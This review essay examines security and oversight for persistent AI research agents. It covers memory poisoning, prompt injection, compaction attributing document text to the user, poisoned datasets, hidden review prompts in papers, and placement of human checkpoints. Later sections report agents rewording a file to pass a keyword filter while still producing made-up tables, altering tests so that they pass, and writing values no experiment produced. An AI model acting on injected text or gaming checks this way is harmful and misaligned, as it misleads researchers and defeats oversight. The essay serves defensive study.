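Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, break the process into four steps: hostile content enters the system, the system keeps it, a later session loads it, and the model acts on it. They tested 486 cases with five models in simulated shopping, travel and finance tasks. On average, the agents saved the content in 77.4% of cases. A later session loaded 86.3% of what they saved, and the model acted on 64.6% of what it loaded. Multiplying these gives

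$$0.774 \times 0.863 \times 0.646 \approx 0.43$$

which is close to the measured success rate of 41.9%. Attacks that planted false facts succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for those that tried to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for those that tried to change its preferences. The figure for facts is the most worrying for research. However, each test began with a hostile request to the agent, which is a more direct route than a web page that the agent happens to find.

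In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents, including scientific articles, legal filings and code, that were each designed to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. When the assistants managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of false memories about things such as preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. For memories intended to change what an agent does, the figures were 91.5% and 6.5%.

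A stored memory's effect depended on the topic of the later conversation. The system retrieved it 90% to 98% of the time when the topics were related, but only 3% to 18% when they weren't. Measured from start to finish, attacks on conversations about related topics succeeded in 41% to 74% of cases, and attacks on agents' actions in 3% to 66%, depending on the model. For unrelated topics, the rate never exceeded 5%. The stages of a research project share a topic, so a false note about sleep stored during the literature review could easily be retrieved during the analysis.

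The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of three live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did in 22. These rates aren't typical, because all 25 attacks had already worked in simulation. The live tests didn't measure later behaviour.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed one hostile text through a series of tasks in five memory systems, all running GPT-5.6-Luna.

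| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Runs that acted on it in the first task | Runs that acted on it in at least one later task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 25.3% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.8% | 86.2% | 23.1% | 38.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.1% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 24.2% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 21.0% | 14.5% |

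In a tool that forgets everything after one task, hostile text could act only during the task where the agent read it, with the probability shown in the fourth column. In tools that keep memory, the chance of it acting later depended heavily on the memory's design. With A-MEM and Memora, the text was considerably more likely to act at some later point than in the first task. It was less likely to do so with Letta and Mem0, although any later actions add to the harm from the first task. When Yang and colleagues tuned the text to each system, the figures in the last column rose to between 30% and 71%.

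The effect weakened when the researchers loaded the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. The text then influenced at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and none in Letta. The many genuine notes in a research project might weaken a hostile note's effect in the same way. But a low rate per task can add up, and in Memora the text still influenced at least one later task in 45% of runs.

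### How text loses its origin

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the harness put the model's summary where a user's message would go. This undermines permission systems that use the user's request to decide what an agent may do, because they then treat the summary as the user's own words.

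In a banking test, the user had named an account for the rent, and a document gave a different one as ordinary data. Permissions based on the summary allowed a payment to the document's account in 91% of cases when one model set the permissions and in 59% when another did. Permissions based on the user's own words never allowed it.

The best summarising models usually flagged hostile instructions but rarely flagged false data. Fei and colleagues prove that there is a limit to what any system can do if it sees only the text. Let $p_L$ be the probability that it accepts a value from a legitimate record, and $p_A$ the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

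$$p_L - p_A \leq \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

where $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the probability distributions of the text the system sees in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much these differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If a forged record looks exactly like a real one, the system has to accept both equally often. For example, a note that says "effect size 0.4" looks the same whether the number came from Paper A or a hostile page. A better summary can't solve this unless the harness also keeps a trustworthy record of the source.

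In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested the summarising components of nine coding agents. Five turn the conversation into one block of plain text before summarising it, and their summaries attributed hostile text from a document to the user in 87% to 100% of tests. The other four store each message's author in a separate field, and none made this mistake.

Codex is in the second group, even though it also puts its summary in the user's place. These findings are compatible, because a summary can correctly attribute a claim to a document while a permission system treats the whole summary as the user's request.

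### False data without instructions

An attacker can mislead an agent without giving it instructions. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), researchers altered public datasets on five topics, such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and added misleading README files. They then asked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to research the topics without mentioning any dataset. To avoid spreading false data, they kept the altered versions in private repositories that appeared public to the agents.

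The agents retrieved the false dataset in 84.2% of 450 runs, and its false findings reached the write-up without a caveat in 49.6% of runs. This second rate was 62.0% for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55.3% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, and 31.3% for Codex with GPT-5.5. The agents flagged a problem in only 6% of runs, and usually attributed it to a mistake rather than manipulation. One agent described a false dataset as preregistered, although nothing in the dataset's description indicated this. Other agents questioned the methods behind the genuine data.

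This experiment is closer to a real research project than the others. Each run went from search to conclusion without a break, so the experiment shows that false data can pass between stages, but it doesn't test whether the data can pass between sessions. A downloaded dataset is a file, though, so the next session would find it in the project folder.

Text can also steer an agent by changing what it looks for. *FORGE* (2026) points out that the documents a research agent reads early influence its later searches as well as its report. In *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents compared fictional consumer products in 3,520 simulated runs. Pages with instructions addressed to AI led the agents to rank the attacker's product first in 5% of runs on well-covered topics and 1% on thinly covered ones. Pages that gave no instructions but promoted an invented measure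 of quality had this effect in 16% and 28% of runs, respectively. In the night-shift study, a page that argued for a misleading definition of sleep might have a similar effect.

Luo, Chen and colleagues also reviewed 34 earlier studies and found none that tested such poisoning from start to finish on a commercial deep-research product, since a live test could mislead real users. This may also be why the most detailed results come from open-source systems. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that a short text on one frequently retrieved page appeared as a source in 38% to 51% of reports.

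### Hidden instructions in scholarly papers

Some researchers have already hidden instructions to AI systems in their papers. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported on such text in manuscripts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before peer review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 examples. The instructions targeted peer reviewers who use AI, and ranged from a request for a positive review to a detailed scheme for judging the paper. The article rejects the defence that hidden instructions catch reviewers who break rules against using AI, because the instructions consistently favoured the authors.

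*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that authors often used white or microscopic text. Similar text has also appeared in journals. On 19 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reported that Taylor & Francis had retracted a study with phrases asking for a positive review. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) covered such prompts in published papers the same day.

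It isn't clear how much injected instructions change AI-written reviews. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, analysed 1,000 AI-written reviews of papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference and found that simple instructions could raise the acceptance rate to as much as 100%. But many of the models recommended accepting over 95% of papers without them. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a hidden prompt from a real manuscript and found no clear benefit, because the model already gave the paper a very high rating.

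The authors aimed these instructions at a single review session. But a research agent that opens the same PDF for a literature review will read them too, and might record in its notes that the study is unusually strong. The cases show that people plant such text in scholarly papers, but none involves an agent that stored the text and acted on it later.

### Marking where text came from

Research on protecting stored content is still at an early stage. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning, and *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports little work specifically on the problem.

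One approach is to keep a record of which messages came from the user, which no summary can overwrite. Fei and colleagues built a gate that authenticates each user message when it arrives and keeps it unchanged through compaction, when the agent's context is summarized. The permission system reads only these messages, while the agent still reads the summary. In 40 attacked test sessions, the agents completed none of the attacker's actions.

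The gate protects what the user said, but if the user leaves a value to a document, the system still has to decide whether to trust that document. This is a serious limitation for research, where most values come from documents. A harness could record which web page 0.4 came from, which would let someone check the value but wouldn't make the page reliable.

Labels also have a limited effect on what an agent concludes. Luo, Chen and colleagues labelled pages that an agent had found by following up an idea from a single source, and told the agent not to base its conclusion on them alone. In tests with two models, this reduced the success rate of the invented quality measure from 20% to 15%. Asking the agent to verify its sources reduced it to 8.8%, but also reduced how often the agent chose the best product when there was no attack, from 100% of runs to 86.2%.

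### Separate permissions for each stage

Permissions can limit the damage even when an agent relies on a false note. In the night-shift study, the agent that searches the web would have no access to the hospital's records, the agent that analyses the records would have no internet connection, and neither could submit the paper. A hostile note might still distort the analysis, but it couldn't make the analysis agent send the records to someone else.

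This arrangement is sensible, but these studies didn't test it on a whole research project. Luo, Chen and colleagues note that fixing an agent's plan before it reads untrusted material can protect actions such as sending a report. It can't protect the direction of the research, because a research plan has to change with what the agent reads.

Strict permissions can also block legitimate work. When Fei and colleagues fixed an agent's permissions at the first request, it completed 12% of later tasks, compared with 68% when the system set new permissions for each request. Setting permissions by stage might be a reasonable compromise, since the researcher could change them at a few known points without basing them on the agent's summary.

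### Checking content before saving it

Pulipaka and colleagues tried telling assistants not to form memories from instructions in documents. After they optimised the wording, none of the six models stored more than 6.2% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs. But when the attack also adapted to the defence, the rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi-K2.6 and from 1.2% to 15.2% for GPT-5.5. Combining a simpler warning with labels around outside content kept both models below 4%, but this may do little for other models, since DeepSeek V4-Pro still stored 68.2% of the memories under the original attack.

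Scanning documents for hostile instructions can help, but it doesn't detect false claims. In the product comparisons, a detector removed every page with instructions to AI and none of the pages that promoted the invented measure.

Gyevnár and colleagues had more success with an audit of the data. The agent looks for papers that use the dataset, checks reputation signals such as download counts, searches for statistical oddities, compares the dataset with related ones, and considers whether someone has manipulated it. With this audit, false findings never reached the write-up without a caveat, and the agents flagged the manipulation in 77.3% of runs. When the agents were only told to behave like rigorous scientists, false findings appeared without a caveat in 16.7% of runs.

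The audit is promising because it tests whether the data are plausible, not just whether the text contains a command. But the agents still used the false dataset in 40% of runs. The best warning signs were statistical anomalies and disagreement with other datasets, so a more careful forgery would probably be harder to catch.

### Deletion and rollback

If an agent has copied a hostile note or an honest mistake into newer notes, the copies can remain after the original is deleted. In the first *MemoryDojo* tests, the agent retrieved a copy in 18% to 40% of the later tasks where it retrieved the hostile text, either alone or with the original. The study didn't test any defences, so it doesn't show how well deletion would work, but anyone deleting the note would clearly have to find the copies too.

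Rolling back to a checkpoint from before the agent read the page removes every later copy in the workspace. It also removes good work, and it requires a log of when the agent opened the page. When ScienceFlow restores a checkpoint, it keeps a summary of later work, which could bring the hostile text back. In the night-shift study, the researcher would need to leave out the summary and repeat the later steps from clean sources. Rollback can't recover hospital records that the agent has already sent elsewhere.

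## Where should checks and human review be placed?

A researcher who moves material between separate tools sees it at each handoff. A persistent agent can make the same handoffs overnight, and the first thing the researcher reads may be a finished draft. Someone then has to deliberately restore the checks that came with moving the material by hand.

### Can people check work they took no part in?

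Zhang uses the term "verification gap" for the worry that people can't reliably check work they took no part in producing. His example is a researcher who has never coded interview transcripts by hand and so can't judge whether an AI's analysis of them picked out the right themes.

The example supports a narrower claim than the one Zhang makes, because it concerns experience with a kind of task, not participation in a particular piece of work. An experienced statistician can review a regression that someone else ran, and journals depend on such reviews. Zhang's own advice that researchers occasionally do by hand the tasks they normally delegate fits the narrower claim.

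Some work is also much easier to check than to produce. Finding Paper A might take an afternoon, but anyone can open it at the right table and see whether the loss of sleep was 15 minutes or 30. Comparing every number in a draft with the output of the analysis requires no statistics, so a simple program can do it.

Other checks take nearly as much effort as the work itself. *Grounded autonomous research* (Huang, 2026) describes a companion study in which an agent read 111 published computational physics papers and reran their calculations. The agent raised substantive concerns about the methods of about 42% of the papers, and 97.7% of these concerns emerged only after it had run the calculations. The agent's concerns are not confirmed errors, but they suggest that reading a finished paper is a weak check. They also count against the broad version of Zhang's claim, because the agent needed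 the means to redo the work but had no part in producing any of the papers.

Reviewers can verify a result more easily when they can look up a source or rerun some code than when the result depends on a judgment that nobody wrote down.

### Human approval between stages

The most obvious safeguard is to stop the agent after each stage and have a person check its work. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) describes an early system with this option. In its co-pilot mode, the researcher reviews the output of each subtask and either lets the system continue or asks it to revise the work, for example by adding a missing paper to the literature review.

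Ten doctoral students reviewed 15 papers that the system had written without such stops, and gave them an average of 3.8 out of 10. An automated reviewer gave the same papers 6.1, slightly above the average for papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The models are now old, but the gap is a reason not to replace human review at these stops with an automated score.

The study provides less evidence on whether the stops helped. Researchers who used co-pilot mode rated experiment quality at 2.38 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for autonomous papers by the same model. But different people rated the two sets of papers, and half of the co-pilot papers were on topics the researchers had chosen themselves.

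In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested where to place human input by running their 23-stage system on ten machine-learning topics with seven levels of human involvement. The system's papers counted as acceptable if they scored at least 5 out of 10.

| When a person steps in | Valid papers, out of 10 topics | Acceptable papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 2 |
| At three fixed gates | 10 | 5 |
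| At six important decisions, early and late | 8 | 7 |
| At every phase boundary | 7 | 3 |
| At every stage | 10 | 5 |
| Only before the experiments | 8 | 3 |
| Only after the experiments | 6 | 3 |

Liu and colleagues report acceptance rates of 87.5% with human input at six important decisions, 50% with human approval at every stage, and 25% with no human input. They conclude that targeted input consistently beats both extremes. But these percentages exclude topics that produced no valid paper. Across all ten topics, targeted input led to seven acceptable papers and approval at every stage led to five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

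Liu and colleagues explain this result by saying that approvals at unimportant stages add noise, but it's hard to see how. Every version received the same input at the stages it covered, so the version with approval at every stage should have had all the useful advice plus some harmless approvals. Random variation between runs seems at least as likely an explanation, and Liu and colleagues note that one unlucky branch can decide how a run turns out. They also give inconsistent counts of the interventions (6 or 19 for targeted input, 23 or 29 for approval at every stage), so we can't work out the benefit per intervention.

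Their individual cases are more useful because they show what early and late review can each do. Early input made one experiment feasible by cutting it from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. Late input made conclusions match the measurements, but it couldn't provide the results of an experiment the system had failed to run.

On another topic, the system compared eight ways of estimating a model's accuracy from a small sample. Without human input, it got zero bias for all eight and wrote a paper anyway. In the targeted version, a person told it to check whether the methods produced different results, and the final paper contained a real comparison.

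*PaperClaw* (2026) suggests that human help mostly prevents runs from failing. One autonomous paper and one guided paper both scored 7.0, while an autonomous run that never got past a feasibility check scored 3.0. This evidence is weak because there are so few papers and they cover different topics.

Human approval is most clearly justified before a step that nobody can undo. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes a pipeline that analyses simulated data, then 10% of the real data, and then stops for a physicist to read the results. The physicist can approve the full analysis, request changes or end the project. The equivalent point in the night-shift study comes just before the agent opens the held-out file, because the researcher can't make those 200 records unseen again, whereas a clumsy paragraph can be rewritten at any time.

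### Linking numbers to code

A reviewer at a checkpoint can't recompute every number, but software can record where each one came from. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, a system that takes a dataset through 17 steps to a manuscript. A reader can click a number in the text to see the formula behind it, then follow links to the table, output file and lines of code that produced it.

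The links make mistakes easier to find but don't prevent them. Data-to-paper wrote ten papers on questions it chose itself. All the tables matched the analyses, yet two papers contained fundamental mistakes. One misinterpreted a correct analysis, and the other used the wrong analysis.

Ifargan and colleagues also asked the system to repeat a published study that compared several predictive models. It made errors in 90% of runs on the full task, but in only 10% to 20% when it had fewer models to compare. With just two or three one-sentence comments from a person, usually about the code, it could produce accurate papers on the full task. This evidence is limited to a few papers and an old version of ChatGPT.

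Zhou's astrophysics pipeline rejects any number without an accepted origin. This only helps if the approved tools work, and agents write those tools, so Zhou checks them too. A new tool has to pass automatic tests and then a code review by a model from a different company before a person decides whether to promote it to the trusted collection.

Zhou tested these checks by planting 65 defects in the tools, such as a reversed sign or a test that can't fail. The automatic tests stopped 18 of them, and the reviewing model stopped 46 of the other 47. The reviewing model also rejected 40 of 69 changes without a planted defect, although most of its objections were about real weaknesses. When Zhou tried eight models as the reviewer, they caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 changes without a planted defect. The three models that caught the most defects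 also rejected the most changes without one.

The pipeline then reproduced 14 published measurements of the black hole system Cygnus X-1 to within three standard errors. But all ten measurements of polarization strength were lower than the published ones, and the pipeline couldn't explain why. Zhou points out that knowing where a number came from (its provenance) doesn't establish that it is right.

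The wrong effect size in the night-shift study would probably pass this check. When a report cites a paper for a number, Zhou's validator doesn't compare the number with the paper's text, because text extracted from PDFs is unreliable. An agent that had read the wrong row of Paper A's results table could cite that table and still pass.

When Liu and colleagues removed such a check, their system's registry of measured numbers, the count of acceptable papers rose from three to five out of ten. Three of those five contained values that no experiment had produced, so the scoring had rewarded fabrication. But the registry did not catch the eight identical zeros, because they were real measurements.

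### Auditing single claims

Most sentences in a paper aren't numbers. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose to make each claim in an agent's report checkable by storing a graph that connects it to its sources through the steps of reasoning in between. They suggest four measures:

- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
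- **Provenance soundness** is the share of citations where the source actually supports the claim.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- **Audit effort** is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

Coverage and soundness can differ, as Kosmos's fully cited but partly inaccurate reports showed.

Rasheed and colleagues also describe a report in which The AI Scientist claimed to have made training more efficient. Accuracy had improved, but the goal was to reduce computation, which had risen by 23%. Checking the accuracy figure would have revealed no error. To catch the mistake, a reviewer had to compare the claim with the original goal, so reviewers need to receive that goal along with the results.

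Their main requirement is that verifying a claim should take far less effort than generating it:

$$E_{\text{verify}} \ll E_{\text{generate}}$$

This standard is awkward for agents because they can write a claim in seconds. It is better to compare the time a check takes with the time a person would need to do the research. Even so, checking a draft with 120 claims at four minutes each would take a full working day.

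Rasheed and colleagues argue, against some developers, that ordinary logs aren't enough, because a log records what an agent did but not why a piece of evidence supports a conclusion. That seems right, but theirs is a perspective paper and doesn't test whether auditing claims improves research. An audit of claims also can't detect what the draft leaves out. For example, if the agent never mentions that some trackers recorded nothing on Sundays, the draft contains no claim about the missing data to check.

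### Fresh sessions that share only files

Huang's pipeline uses a different safeguard: it divides a computational physics project into 47 sessions, each of which starts with an empty context and gets information about earlier work only from files. The sessions are grouped into six phases, starting with a search of 11,083 recent papers for a research question and ending with the finished manuscript. The run took about six days.

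In the pilot phase, the agent has to reproduce published results before it can use the same methods on its own question. One of its first calculations, of a magnetic property of manganese telluride, gave a value 2.44 times the published one. The result passed every internal check, and the agent rated its confidence in it as high. In a later session with instructions to look for faults, the agent found the published value, had to compare it with its own, and withdrew the high rating.

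Huang then ran the project without the pilot phase. The agent had the same rules and technical notes, and it wrote the published value of 0.176 into its own files. It calculated 0.066 and never compared the two numbers, despite four rounds of critical review in fresh sessions. Each version ran only once, so the runs are weak evidence of how often this would happen. But they show that an agent can store the right evidence and review its own work without checking its results against that evidence, so the pipeline has to require that check.

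#### How much people helped

Huang counted nine human messages during the sessions. Four supplied papers from behind paywalls, four restarted work after crashes or similar interruptions, and one was about the state of the computing. The researcher also added three general rules to the agent's notes after failed attempts to reproduce published results. One rule requires the agent to run certain diagnostics before it chooses a way to represent the electrons.

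Huang classifies all of this help as operational rather than scientific. That gives the agent too much credit, since working out why a calculation failed and turning the answer into a rule requires a physicist. Still, the help came at a sensible point, because a researcher knows where to look after a failed reproduction, but not after a routine request for approval.

After the run, Huang found that the published value was itself unreliable because it depended on particular technical choices. The pipeline had detected symptoms of this problem but wasn't designed to check whether the paper was wrong. Huang therefore concludes that matching one published result shows that a finding is consistent with the literature, but not that it is true.

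#### Why drop the conversation?

A long conversation contains the evidence, but also the agent's earlier arguments, its failed attempts and its confidence in its conclusions. The experiments on contextual drag showed that failed attempts can make a model's next answer worse. In a new session, an agent can read the same data and code without having just argued for a particular result.

Zhou's code reviewer also keeps no memory between submissions. Zhou cites an experiment in which claims of earlier approval made reviewing agents more likely to approve insecure code. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that work on the theory and the experiments for the same paper. When these agents shared too much context early on, they adopted the same framing and had the same blind spots. The papers improved once the agents exchanged results only at set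 points. The developers report this from experience and give no measured comparison.

When a new stage starts without the earlier conversation, the files still carry state forward, but anything nobody wrote down is lost. The files can also pass on the confidence that a fresh start should remove. If one session writes "effect size confirmed" in the notes, the next will begin with that conclusion.

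### One researcher's record

These tests give little evidence of how much checking a persistent agent needs in everyday use. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) describes the author's own work with one in preventive medicine and public health. In the first 115 days, up to 25 May 2026, 889 dated sections of notes matched a keyword list covering failures, verification, corrections and protocols.

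The search matched any section with a word such as "failed", "risk", "lesson" or "fixed". It found 889, which was 62% of the dated sections in that period. This isn't a count of failures, because a note that a test hadn't failed could match, and one problem could appear in several sections or in none.

By 2 December, the total had risen to 1,340 of 2,444 sections, but the rate had dropped from about 9.3 to 2.5 per active day. The agent may have caused fewer problems, or Alzahrani may have taken fewer notes or done different work, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

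A self-observed case like this can show that a researcher kept such a system going for ten months, and that checks and corrections remained a regular part of the notes. Because Alzahrani designed, used and evaluated the system, with no comparison period or outside assessment, we can't tell from it how often the agent failed, whether its persistence helped, or whether the research was good. Alzahrani suggests that a better study would list the intended products in advance, record the human time spent on each, and have someone independent decide whether to accept them.

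*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of rules for coding agents, is also about its author's own system but is easier to check. It lists each incident in its own row with the date, how it was detected, the fix and whether it happened again. A second model classified all the incidents without seeing the first classification. The author counted a problem as not recurring only if at least seven days had passed since the fix.

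### What checks cost

A researcher who approves every stage of Liu and colleagues' system makes 23 decisions for one paper. If the answer is nearly always "yes", the researcher may start approving without reading. Zhang cites a field experiment in which GPT-4 improved management consultants' work on tasks it could do well but made their work worse on tasks it couldn't, because the consultants relied on it too much.

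Liu and colleagues try to save time by having the system pause only when it is uncertain, and less often at stages the researcher has usually approved. This works well if the researcher has been reading the material. If they have just been clicking "continue", the system will pause less often at the stages they weren't checking. A laboratory could test its reviewers by occasionally planting a wrong number, much as Zhou planted defects in the tools.

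Strict automatic reviewers also slow the work down. If one in ten new tools is defective and Zhou's reviewer performs as it did in the test, only about 16% of its rejections would be of defective tools. The rest would send agents back to revise tools that may have had minor weaknesses but no serious fault.

Agents can pass a check without fixing the problem it was meant to catch. Zhou's automatic tests reject files containing certain words that tend to accompany invented data. When they rejected a file containing the word "synthetic", the agent reworded and resubmitted it. The file passed, although it still created made-up tables. The tables were only for testing the software, so they did no harm, but an agent could disguise invented results in the same way. Zhou also cites an experiment with programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. The strongest model passed the tests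 in 54% of the tasks, sometimes by altering the tests. Zhou therefore keeps the code for the checks where the agents can't change it.

Abdelmoneum and colleagues block a high score for five faults, including placeholder text and main findings without a pointer to the evidence. They caution that their gates can confirm that a project has the required files and structure, but not that the science is correct. An agent can satisfy a rule that every finding needs a pointer by pointing to an irrelevant table.

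People shouldn't do every check, either. Software can compare hundreds of numbers with a registry, a task that would tire a person, and a model may be better than a busy researcher at reviewing code. None of these studies tested people and models on the same planted defects, so they don't show which is better. But requiring a person to approve work that a program can check exactly adds delay for little benefit.

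A reasonable plan for the night-shift study would have three stops for human review, compared with five each in meta-pipe and scholar-skill. The researcher would check the effect size in Paper A before accepting the sample size, approve the final plan before the agent opens the held-out file, and compare the draft's conclusions with the original hypothesis before submission. Software would check the numbers and citations between these stops.

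### What to pass on

At each handoff, the system must select what the next agent receives. In the table, "discard" means leaving something out of that agent's context. The full record should stay in an archive, where a person can still consult it.

At least one experiment supports each entry marked "tested", though usually on a different task, such as managing email, solving maths problems or analysing company filings. The other entries are recommendations based on the arguments and individual cases.

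| Handoff | Keep | Restate | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review to design | Source values for checking each number (tested); reasons for rejecting papers | The definition of each measure, such as sleep over 24 hours | Claims without a source; instructions found in documents |
| Design to exploratory analysis | The dated plan and the sample-size calculation | The researcher's rules, in their own words (tested) | The conversation from the literature review |
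| Failed attempt to next attempt | A short note on what failed and why | The goal | The full failed attempt (tested) |
| Several versions of a study to one | Validation scores | The rule for choosing between versions | Test scores (tested) |
| Exploration to held-out test | The final plan and code | The hypothesis and the decision rule | Exploratory results |
| Analysis to draft | A registry of measured numbers (tested); known problems with the data | The original hypothesis | Numbers without a recorded origin |
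| Draft to reviewer | Code and logs, including discarded analyses (tested) | The question the study set out to answer | Earlier approvals (tested) |
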